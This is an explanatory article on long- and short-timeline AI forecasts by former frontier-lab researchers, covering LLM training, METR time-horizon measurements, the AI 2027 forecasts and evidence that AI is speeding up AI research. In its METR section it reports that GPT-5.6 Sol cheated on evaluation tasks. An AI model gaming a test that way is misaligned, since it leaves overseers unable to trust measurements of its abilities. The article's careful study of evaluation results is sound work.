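# Long-timeline and LLM-skeptical forecasts by people who left frontier AI labs

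## Who made these forecasts and what they were forecasting

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a specified level of ability. Many of the best-known timelines come from people at frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that train the most capable general AI models. Leaders of these companies often expect human-level AI within a few years. Several prominent researchers who left them thought it would take much longer or doubted that it would come from large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Other former staff wrote widely read pieces arguing that human-level AI is close.

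Six people account for most of this debate. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, worked there in 2016 and 2017, directed AI at Tesla until 2022, and returned to OpenAI for a year, as VentureBeat reported. He left again in February 2024 and said no particular event or drama was the reason, according to Gizmodo (2024). In October 2025 he predicted that capable AI agents were a decade away. He changed his mind about coding agents within months, and in May 2026 he joined another frontier lab, Anthropic, as Axios reported in *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

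Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist. *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Metz, 2024) reported his exit on May 14, 2024, and he now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on neural networks, and in 2013 became founding director of the research lab at what is now Meta. *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025) relayed news of his plan to leave in November 2025, and by early 2026 he was executive chairman of his own company, AMI Labs. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, led DeepMind's lab in Edmonton until Google's parent company closed it in early 2023. DeepMind offered the lab's researchers jobs at its other offices, but Sutton said in *AI pioneer eyes new Alberta-based venture after parting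 ways with Google's DeepMind* (Snyder, 2023) that he would stay in Alberta and stop working for Google.

The two forecasters with short timelines, Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner, both left OpenAI in April 2024. Kokotajlo, whom Fortune (2024) listed among departing safety researchers, went on to lead the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, allegedly for leaking information. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, Aschenbrenner denied that the document he had shared was sensitive and said that OpenAI had cited his warnings to the board as a reason for firing him.

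One person's lab closed, another lost his job in a dispute, and a third said nothing had happened at all, so the departures themselves are not good evidence of beliefs about timelines. But the six are not neutral. SSI had raised $3 billion by late 2025 on the premise that a different technical approach is worth funding, LeCun sought investors for another approach, and Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund that bets on AI.

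### How a large language model works

An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its first and largest training stage is pretraining. Engineers gather a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet, and software cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in the text, the network uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every possible next token. The training program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. Repeating these small corrections many times is called gradient descent.

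Training reduces the average penalty −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token that actually appeared at position t. The penalty is about 0.69 if the network gave that token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. LeCun explains in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that nobody can say for certain which word will follow a given sentence, but a list of probabilities is easy to produce because the number of words is limited.

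Karpathy gave his forecast in *AGI is still a decade away*, a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He also said there that pretraining does two separate things. The network picks up a lot of knowledge, and it learns general procedures for spotting and continuing patterns. He regards these procedures as the intelligent part.

A pretrained model continues text and is not yet much of an assistant. Developers next train it on good answers written by experts. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries things and the training program adjusts it toward whatever earned a reward. Sometimes people provide the reward by rating the model's answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers. In Karpathy's example, a model makes a hundred attempts at a math problem with a known answer, three of them reach that answer, and the program makes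 every token in those three attempts more probable in future. Sutskever described the same procedure for longer tasks to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The model may take thousands of steps before it produces a solution, a grader scores the solution, and that one score becomes the training signal for every step. In this simple form of RL, the model learns nothing until the solution is scored. Based on what people were posting on Twitter, Sutskever believed that by late 2025 labs were using more computing power for RL than for pretraining.

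After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed. When someone uses the model, everything else it has to work with is in its context window: the instructions, any documents the user has supplied, and the text the model has produced so far. The model generates one token, adds it to the window, and repeats. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the window to working memory. An LLM asked about a book from memory will get it roughly right, but its answers improve a lot if the user pastes in the chapter.

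Patel compared how much a model stores in its weights and in its context window, using Llama 3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text. The weights store roughly 0.07 bits per training token. The context window holds about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. But the model starts each new window from the same weights and keeps nothing from earlier windows unless other software has saved notes and put them back in. Lasting learning from experience after training is called continual learning, and its absence comes up repeatedly in the long-timeline forecasts.

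An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. In a coding agent, the LLM writes a command, a program runs it, the result goes into the context window, and the LLM generates the next step.

### What a date means

A useful forecast names a milestone and spreads probability over the years in which it might arrive, and Sutton came closest to doing this. In BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*, an interview from the week of his award in March 2025, he gave human-like intelligence a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. That leaves a 50% chance that it arrives later or never. Sutskever gave a range without saying how confident he was in it. Karpathy gave a single round number, which he described as an intuition from about 15 years of watching how other people's predictions turned out.

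Forecasts spread over many years can be reduced to a single year in several ways, which often causes confusion. Suppose a forecaster assigns 15, 12, 10, 9 and 8 percent to the years 2028 to 2032 and spreads the remaining 46 percent thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2028, while the median, the year by which the chance passes 50 percent, is 2032. Both are valid summaries of the same forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* largely corrects newspaper stories about Kokotajlo's supposed retreat. Reporters had compared the group's old most likely year with a newer median, which made the shift look bigger than it was, and some had attributed a colleague's numbers to Kokotajlo.

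### Five milestones that get confused

Karpathy's ten-year forecast was for agents in a strict sense, meaning something "almost like an employee or an intern" that a manager would choose to hire and could teach on the job. The day after the interview came out, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted the conflict with his own view. He had just accepted 2025 as "the year of agents" because coding agents that run tools in a loop were already working well. Both men could be right, because they meant different things by "agents".

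Karpathy recalled that in OpenAI's early days, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant a system that could do any economically valuable task at human performance or better, and he still uses that definition. Most people now leave out physical work without saying so. Karpathy called this a major concession, and guessed that work a person could do entirely from home makes up 10 to 20 percent of the economy. If that guess is right, a company could announce AGI under the narrower definition while its system still couldn't do most of the world's work.

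Forecasters with short timelines focus on when AI could automate AI research, because that could speed up progress in AI. Kokotajlo's group uses a milestone called the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Replacing the best AI researchers is a harder milestone, since researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running. Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which brought him wide attention in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025), discusses AI that can do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, a milestone between those two.

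Sutskever is forecasting a system that learns as well as a person. He dislikes the way people use "AGI" and points out that a human being doesn't fit the usual description, because any individual lacks a huge amount of knowledge and learns it over time. He imagines something more like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows rather little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

Superintelligence usually means AI far better than the best people at nearly everything. Sutskever barely separates it from AGI, because he thinks a machine that learned like a person could learn every job and would become superhuman as a result. LeCun also prefers the word superintelligence to AGI, but for another reason. He thinks human intelligence is specialized, a set of abilities that evolved because they were useful, and that no system can be good at every possible problem. He therefore uses "human-level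 AI" for a machine with all of a person's capabilities, and "advanced machine intelligence" for the kind of intelligence seen in animals as well as people. He thinks current systems do not come close to that kind of intelligence.

These milestones do not follow a single order of difficulty. An Automated Coder might be very bad at running a warehouse, and Sutskever's learner might, on its first day, write worse code than the chatbots of 2025.

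| Forecaster | Lab left | Year left | Forecast made | Milestone and date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | DeepMind | 2023 | March 2025 | Human-like intelligence: 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 |
| Karpathy | OpenAI | 2024 | October 2025 | Agent that could be hired like an intern: about a decade |
| Sutskever | OpenAI | 2024 | November 2025 | System that learns as well as a person: 5 to 20 years |
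| LeCun | Meta | Around the end of 2025 | Reported November 2025 | Mature world models: about a decade |
| Aschenbrenner | OpenAI | 2024 (fired) | June 2024 | AI that can do an AI researcher's job: plausible by 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI | 2024 | April 2026 | Automated Coder: median of mid-2028 |

Smith reports only that LeCun expected world models to take about a decade to mature. A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. LeCun considers this technology necessary for human-level AI, which could come later still. Kokotajlo's entry goes out of date quickly, since his median had been late 2029 only three months earlier and the group planned to revise its forecasts every quarter.

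### A late date and a wrong method

People often conflate the claim that AGI is far off with the claim that LLMs will not lead to it, partly because the same interviews tend to contain both. The first claim is about when AGI will arrive, and the second is about how. According to Fortune (2025), the host of one technology podcast treated Karpathy's forecast as a second blow to the field, weeks after Sutton had called LLMs a dead end. Karpathy had not called LLMs a dead end.

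In October 2025 Karpathy called his timeline five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions, but he still expected to build on LLMs. He said his early attempt at OpenAI to make an agent that used a keyboard and mouse had failed because language models did not yet exist to supply the understanding it needed. "You have to get the language model first," he told Patel. Asked about AI ten years on, he guessed that it would still be a giant neural network trained by gradient descent.

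Sutskever held nearly the opposite view. He expected current methods to earn the companies large revenues but to "go some distance and then peter out", and he thought that just making everything a hundred times bigger would not transform the result. Yet his range of 5 to 20 years runs from about 2030 to 2045, so it starts five years before Karpathy's date. He thought someone, possibly SSI, would find the missing idea.

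Sutton's doubts about language models predate all of these forecasts. In February 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, he told Snyder that he did not see them as the most fruitful way to make fundamental progress. Two years later he still did not expect them to lead to what he calls full intelligence, but he gave human-like AI a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2030, which most people would not consider a long timeline. LeCun also rejects the LLM route and says the field needs several conceptual breakthroughs, but he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain.

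Different evidence bears on a forecast's date and on its choice of method. If an LLM-based agent were doing an intern's job in 2028, Karpathy's date would be wrong, but his choice of method would look good. The same agent would count against Sutton's and LeCun's views, although LeCun could fairly reply that office work on a screen is a weak test of whether a machine understands the physical world. A human-level system built around a world model in 2029 would show that LeCun was right about method and that everyone who had said "decades" was wrong about timing.

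LeCun criticizes what he calls pure LLMs, which produce one token after another and never search among possible answers. In LeCun and Manyika, he accepts that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, but he says these are no longer pure LLMs. As developers add more components around the language model, it becomes harder to say whether the whole system counts as an LLM and whether its success would prove him wrong.

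## The case for short timelines made by other former staff

Aschenbrenner extrapolated from the growth in the inputs to AI models, mainly computing power, while Kokotajlo's group, in *AI 2027*, extrapolated from the growth in the models' capabilities, measured by the length of the tasks they complete. Both projected that AI would be able to do AI research within a few years, and both expected progress to speed up sharply from there.

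### Counting orders of magnitude

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) describes the AGI Aschenbrenner had in mind as technology that does complex knowledge work at least as well as people.

Aschenbrenner measured AI progress in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, each of which is a factor of ten. A threefold increase is about half an OOM and a hundredfold increase is two, so adding OOMs multiplies the gains. He added the gains from using more computing power for each new model to the gains from algorithms that get the same result with less, and called the total "effective compute." An algorithm that needs a third of the computing power counts for as much as tripling the number of chips.

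The essay's abstract, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), puts each kind of gain at about 0.5 OOMs a year. Together they make one OOM, or a tenfold increase, every year, so the four years from GPT-4 in 2023 to 2027 bring four OOMs, or 10,000 times the effective compute. According to the summary *Situational Awareness Is the AI Acceleration Thesis in One Place*, Aschenbrenner's own range was 3 to 6 OOMs. His best guess was about 5, which is ten times more effective compute than the simple sum gives. The dates may explain part of the difference, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and the end of 2027 is nearly five years later.

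The difference matters because the argument extrapolates from past progress. Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and that over those four years models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler. Five more orders of magnitude would be another jump of about that size, which he expected to produce AI that could do an AI researcher's job. Four would be a slightly smaller jump than the earlier one, and three would be much smaller.

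He also expected gains that he left out of the sum. A raw language model has abilities that people can't easily use, and he thought simple changes, which he called "unhobbling", would release them. Examples include letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers and connecting it to tools. He expected such changes to turn chatbots into something like remote coworkers by 2027, able to read the company's documents, think for longer about hard problems and use a computer as an employee does.

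Aschenbrenner's sum of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute does not include how much ability each OOM adds. He measured ability in school years, which are a loose scale, since GPT-4 did well on many school exams but could not have planned and finished a week-long school project on its own. In his defense, he wrote that the people who trusted these trendlines had correctly predicted the advances of the previous few years. That record is a good reason to expect better models from more effective compute, but it does not show how many OOMs it would take to produce an AI researcher.

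Some readers doubted the unhobbling more than the sum, because context windows had already grown long by 2024 without turning chatbots into agents. That objection is much weaker now, because by mid-August 2026 coding agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

### How METR measures time horizons

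Nine months after Aschenbrenner's essay, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed a much better scale than school years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first timed people with relevant expertise on each task. *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* has the details. METR paid extra for speed or success, and people failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. The geometric mean of the successful times became the length of the task. METR then gave the same tasks to 12 models released between 2019 and 2025, with no time limit, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

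p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which is close to a quarter.

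A two-hour horizon describes a model's success on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check. It does not mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can do half of what an office worker does in two hours.

GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was two seconds, and o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, reached nearly two hours. Over that period the horizon doubled about every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. Growth then sped up. After METR revised its task suite in early 2026, a post titled *METR Time Horizons* put the recent rate at about tenfold a year, but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely people rely on the trend. The AI Futures Project, for instance, called METR's test the best benchmark available for extrapolating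 to very capable AIs.

The newest horizons are also the least certain. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so the test soon had too few hard tasks to measure strong models. In June 2026 METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives three results: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if the runs with cheating are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of them robust. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, so the two larger figures are far outside the range the test covers.

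Even by the strictest of those figures, growth has kept up with the trend. The rise from 50 minutes in February 2025 to 11.3 hours in June 2026 is nearly fourteenfold, or a doubling about every four months. Leaving out the cheating runs gives a doubling every two and a half months. Both doubling times are rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgment than at coding.

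METR fits its curve on the assumption that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder by the same amount. In late 2026, Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* dropped that assumption and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the growth as horizons rose from 2 to 30 minutes was an artifact of measuring ability by task length. But the best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, and their horizons have kept doubling since.

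In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human completion times, which METR treats as exact even for tasks that few people or nobody finished. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would shift a forecast by only about five months if horizons double every four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried. He could not test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

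### Extending the line to a superhuman coder

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. Two of Kokotajlo's collaborators, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), made the forecast behind its dates, *Timelines Forecast*, with help from the forecasting company FutureSearch. They estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, which they defined as an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 of these agents for every human research engineer it employs, using 5% of its computing power. The definition covers writing the code for experiments but not deciding which experiments to run.

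Their simpler method extends METR's trend, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and doubling it every 4.5 months. Jurkovic guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half of work, or roughly 250 hours, which is a thousand times the starting value. Reaching it would take ten doublings, or 45 months from March 2025, which is the end of 2028.

The two forecasters also gave a probability of 40 to 45% to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The sum then becomes

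4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹) ≈ 29 months,

which ends in August 2027. Switching curves brings the date forward by 16 months without any change in the data.

This faster curve is the most fragile part of the method. Its doubling times add up to no more than 45 months, however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a ten-year horizon on tasks like METR's, with a range of one month to 1,200 years. With a steady doubling time, a ten-year horizon arrives in 2031. On the faster curve, it arrives in the spring of 2028, and a 1,200-year horizon follows about four months later. Choosing the faster curve therefore more or less sets the date before anyone considers how good the models are.

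Lifland and Jurkovic had reasons for considering a curve that reaches an infinite horizon. METR's data for 2024 and early 2025 showed a doubling time of 3.5 months, half the long-run figure, although they admitted that this was based on few models. They also thought that, for people at least, going from one-month to two-month projects is easier than going from one-day to two-day projects, because the skills are mostly the same. An infinite horizon is also less absurd than it sounds, since it only means that the AI succeeds at any task a person could do, however long. These are fair reasons to think the curve is possible, but they don't show that it is likely. The forecasters later added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment.

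Their published medians for a superhuman coder were later than the scenario's date of March 2027. After allowing for factors outside the models, Jurkovic's median was 2028, Lifland's was 2030 and the FutureSearch forecasters' was 2033. The year 2027 was only one of the most likely single years. That May, after feedback, Lifland moved the medians of both his models later by about two years.

### From benchmarks to messy work

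Most software work can't be checked automatically, and Lifland and Jurkovic's other method accounts for this. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of realistic, automatically scored AI research tasks on which experts typically scored 0.66 after eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI to reach 1.5, about the level of the best people, in 2026. They then listed the abilities such a system would still lack and estimated how many months each would take to develop at the 2024 pace of progress.

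| Ability still missing | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague goal, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to frontier labs | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Running many agents fast and cheaply | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
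| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Medians don't strictly add up, but as a rough guide the columns come to 43, 33 and 75 months. The forecasters mostly agreed about longer tasks. They disagreed most about working without clear feedback, which FutureSearch expected to take 18 months and Jurkovic three. The FutureSearch forecasters explained their doubts in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, pointing out that a system that mastered RE-Bench would be handling about 500 lines of code and eight hours of work in a controlled setting, and that every further step also makes the tasks longer.

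A list like this can omit gaps that nobody has thought of. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that this kind of forecast has a bad record, because people are poor at guessing which abilities a job requires and find new gaps as soon as AI closes the old ones. It also includes a reply that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal than RE-Bench is, though the reply concedes that people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess. The forecasters' last row allows for unknown gaps, but FutureSearch's figure for it is nearly five times Jurkovic's.

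METR's November tests support FutureSearch's worry about vague goals. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely cause is that RL works best when a program can check the answer immediately, which isn't possible for a new research direction. Karpathy describes a similar weakness when he complains that models write unusual code badly.

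Still, a superhuman coder does not have to invent evaluations or choose research directions, so poor judgment is less of an obstacle to building one than to the stages that follow.

### From faster coding to superintelligence

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence follows the superhuman coder within about a year because AI speeds up AI research. The speedup is expressed as a multiplier, which compares the pace of AI progress with what people would manage without AI's help. Lifland and Jurkovic use an illustrative multiplier of 8.5 for the superhuman coder, so progress that would take people a year without AI takes about six weeks. That progress produces better AI researchers, which raise the multiplier further, and the cycle repeats.

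Whether this becomes an explosion depends on how the multiplier changes. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research, and each further year's worth of progress doubles it again. The first year's worth takes six months, the next takes three, the one after that takes six weeks, and the infinite series adds up to 12 months. If the multiplier stays at two, ten years' worth of progress takes five years, which is fast but not an explosion. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which reduces the multiplier's effect.

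A shortage of computing power for experiments could also limit how much agents speed up AI research. An agent can write the code for a training run in minutes, but the run still needs thousands of chips. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for this by guessing that agents at the RE-Bench level might make researchers 50% more productive but speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%, because experiments would have to wait for computers. They also treated algorithms as half of all AI progress, so the overall gain would be 7 or 8%. *Comments on AI 2027* also objects to the forecast's assumption that computing power and algorithms will keep improving exponentially after 2028, at half the earlier rate. If the growth in chips slows more than that, slow AI progress becomes more likely in the years when the skeptics expect it.

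People's time can be a bottleneck in the same way. Thomas Kwa of METR examined what Anthropic's sharp rise in code output implies for research. A participant in the discussion of his essay pointed out that if researchers spend half their time on things other than coding, and the research needs both, even infinitely fast coding can at most double their output.

The best reply is that a lab can get more out of the same computing power. Agents can catch bugs before an expensive run starts and try ideas on small models first. By definition, a superhuman coder needs only 5% of the company's computers, which leaves the rest for experiments. If models learn to judge ideas, AI will also be able to do the half of the work that isn't coding. But this reply depends on models being able to judge ideas, which METR found to be their weakest ability.

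### How much AI research AI already does

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a few months after Aschenbrenner's window ends.

OpenAI followed this up on November 18 with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported rates of 79% for monitoring training runs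 and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

The success rate doubled in seven months, which is fast, and the tasks were real work inside a lab rather than benchmarks. But the figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed over the period, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out. If researchers learned what agents do badly and stopped delegating it, the success rate would rise even if the models didn't improve. On the other hand, OpenAI says researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks over time, which would hide some of the improvement.

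The 25% figure is evidence that AI still has coding skills to learn, not only judgment. If agents monitor training runs well but usually fail to write serving code, engineers spend a growing share of their time on that code.

How much people use AI is weaker evidence than how often it succeeds. Using its customer prices, OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Such answers deserve caution. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and its framing, and partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

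OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgment. When the company asked them about certain ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said its coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. As of August, very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. Checking also takes time. OpenAI released a large batch of AI-generated mathematics on October 6, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

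Anthropic measures something closer to the multiplier's cause, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic estimates that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude produced some of the ratings behind the estimate, so an outside check was important.

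With unusual access to internal data, METR found in the autumn that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial speed-up, which makes wishful thinking an unlikely explanation for the result. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

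This is the best evidence so far that the loop in *AI 2027* has started. But it is not a controlled experiment, and a lab that is also adding chips and staff could be improving faster because of those. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states plainly that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR reported no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop a further speed-up, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too, so outsiders can't check the part most relevant to runaway acceleration.

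A speed-up of about two is compatible with both futures in the arithmetic above. To tell them apart, METR would have to repeat the measurement and see whether the multiplier keeps rising as the models improve or levels off because chips and human judgment run short. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining three-quarters of the work will be no harder to automate than the first quarter, even though that remainder includes much of the choosing and judging of ideas that OpenAI's researchers still do themselves.

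## Karpathy's estimate of a decade and his change of mind about agents

In a forecast that came out on October 17, 2025, Karpathy responded to the claim by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others that 2025 was the year of agents. He told Patel that it would be more accurate to talk about the decade of agents. Karpathy used the coding agents Claude and Codex every day and found them extremely impressive. But he said Patel didn't give his employees' work to an agent because agents "just don't work." He said they weren't intelligent enough or good enough with images and other media, couldn't operate a computer properly, and didn't remember what people told them. He thought solving all of these problems would take about a decade.

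Karpathy expected agents to keep improving throughout that decade, so a very useful coding agent in 2026 would not by itself prove him wrong. The interview sounded bleak mainly because of how he described the agents available that autumn, and he withdrew that description within months.

### Where the ten years came from

Patel asked Karpathy why he had said ten years and not one or fifty. Karpathy said the problems seemed solvable but difficult, and when he averaged everything out, without offering a model or calculation, it felt like a decade.

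The feeling came largely from watching researchers attempt things too early. Around 2013, they began training agents to play Atari games, and OpenAI also put much of its early effort into games. Karpathy considers this a misstep, because he never saw how playing games would lead to something like an AI accountant. Throughout his career, he had also heard reputable people give very short timelines and get them wrong. In his point-by-point review of the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz singled out Karpathy's wish for better-calibrated forecasts, partly because mistakes could have geopolitical consequences. Other people's overconfidence is a good reason to distrust a two-year timeline, but it helps much less in choosing between five years and ten.

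Karpathy described one experiment that bears on the pace of progress. A few years earlier, he had rebuilt the neural network that LeCun trained to read handwritten digits in 1989. He halved its error by applying algorithmic improvements from the following 33 years. To improve it further, he needed ten times as much training data and much longer training. He concluded that data, chips, software and algorithms all have to improve together, and he expected the next ten years to bring about as much change as the last ten.

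Mowshowitz thought it rather crazy to expect 2025 to 2035 to resemble 2015 to 2025, because investment had become huge and AI was already speeding up AI research. He also doubted that every ingredient has to improve, since developers can make up for slow progress in one by putting more into the others. His point about investment is hard to answer, because Karpathy's experiment is good evidence that past progress drew on many ingredients but gives no reason to expect them to keep improving at the old pace.

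Karpathy called his timelines five to ten times more pessimistic than the mood at a San Francisco AI house party or on Twitter. In the same post, written after the interview, he called them "still quite optimistic" compared with a rising tide of AI deniers and skeptics. Mowshowitz calculated that if ten years is five to ten times the partygoers' estimate, they expected AGI in one or two years. He added that the people he followed mostly expected it in four to ten years. Compared with them, Karpathy was only at the cautious end of the normal range.

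Many people who reacted to the interview ignored the optimistic half of the comparison. According to Fortune, the chief executive of a prediction-market company wrote that if the interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, found it strange that the "anti hype" position was now that AGI was one decade away, since a decade might not be enough time to prepare. Karpathy shared the industry's view that the technology would transform the world, but he expected it to take longer.

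### What happened with nanochat

Karpathy's best evidence came from writing nanochat, which he released on October 13. Its roughly 8,000 lines of code cover every step of building a small version of ChatGPT. According to Willison, training the model takes four hours on eight rented graphics processors and costs about $100. Twelve hours of training produce something slightly better than GPT-2. Karpathy spent a little over a month on the code, which he intended as teaching material. He tried using coding agents to write it, but in a post that Willison quoted, he called them "net unhelpful".

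The clearest failure involved the eight GPUs. Each GPU works on its own share of the training text and calculates corrections to the model's weights. The program then has to combine these corrections so that all eight copies of the model stay the same. PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks, has a ready-made container for this called Distributed Data Parallel. Karpathy didn't need it because he had written his own routine inside the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the weights. The agents kept trying to make him use the container anyway. He thought they had memorized the usual method so thoroughly that they kept misreading code that worked differently.

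The agents also bloated the code by adding error handling everywhere, as if they were writing commercial software, although Karpathy had deliberately made assumptions that left most of these checks unnecessary. They used outdated functions several times. He could have cleaned all of this up, but then the agents would have saved him no work.

Models did help in two places. One was the code that generates a report, which was routine and not critical. The other was the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Karpathy was rewriting it in Rust, a programming language he was fairly new to, but he had a Python version he fully understood and tests to catch mistakes in the new one. For most of the rest he used autocomplete. He went to the right place in the file and typed a few letters, and the model finished the code. That was quicker than explaining in English what he wanted.

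Patel said that if models are especially bad at the kind of programming that would improve the next model, the intelligence explosion in scenarios like *AI 2027* should come later. Karpathy agreed that this was why his timelines were "a bit longer". He said models were not very good at writing code that nobody had written before, which is what people building AI models are trying to write.

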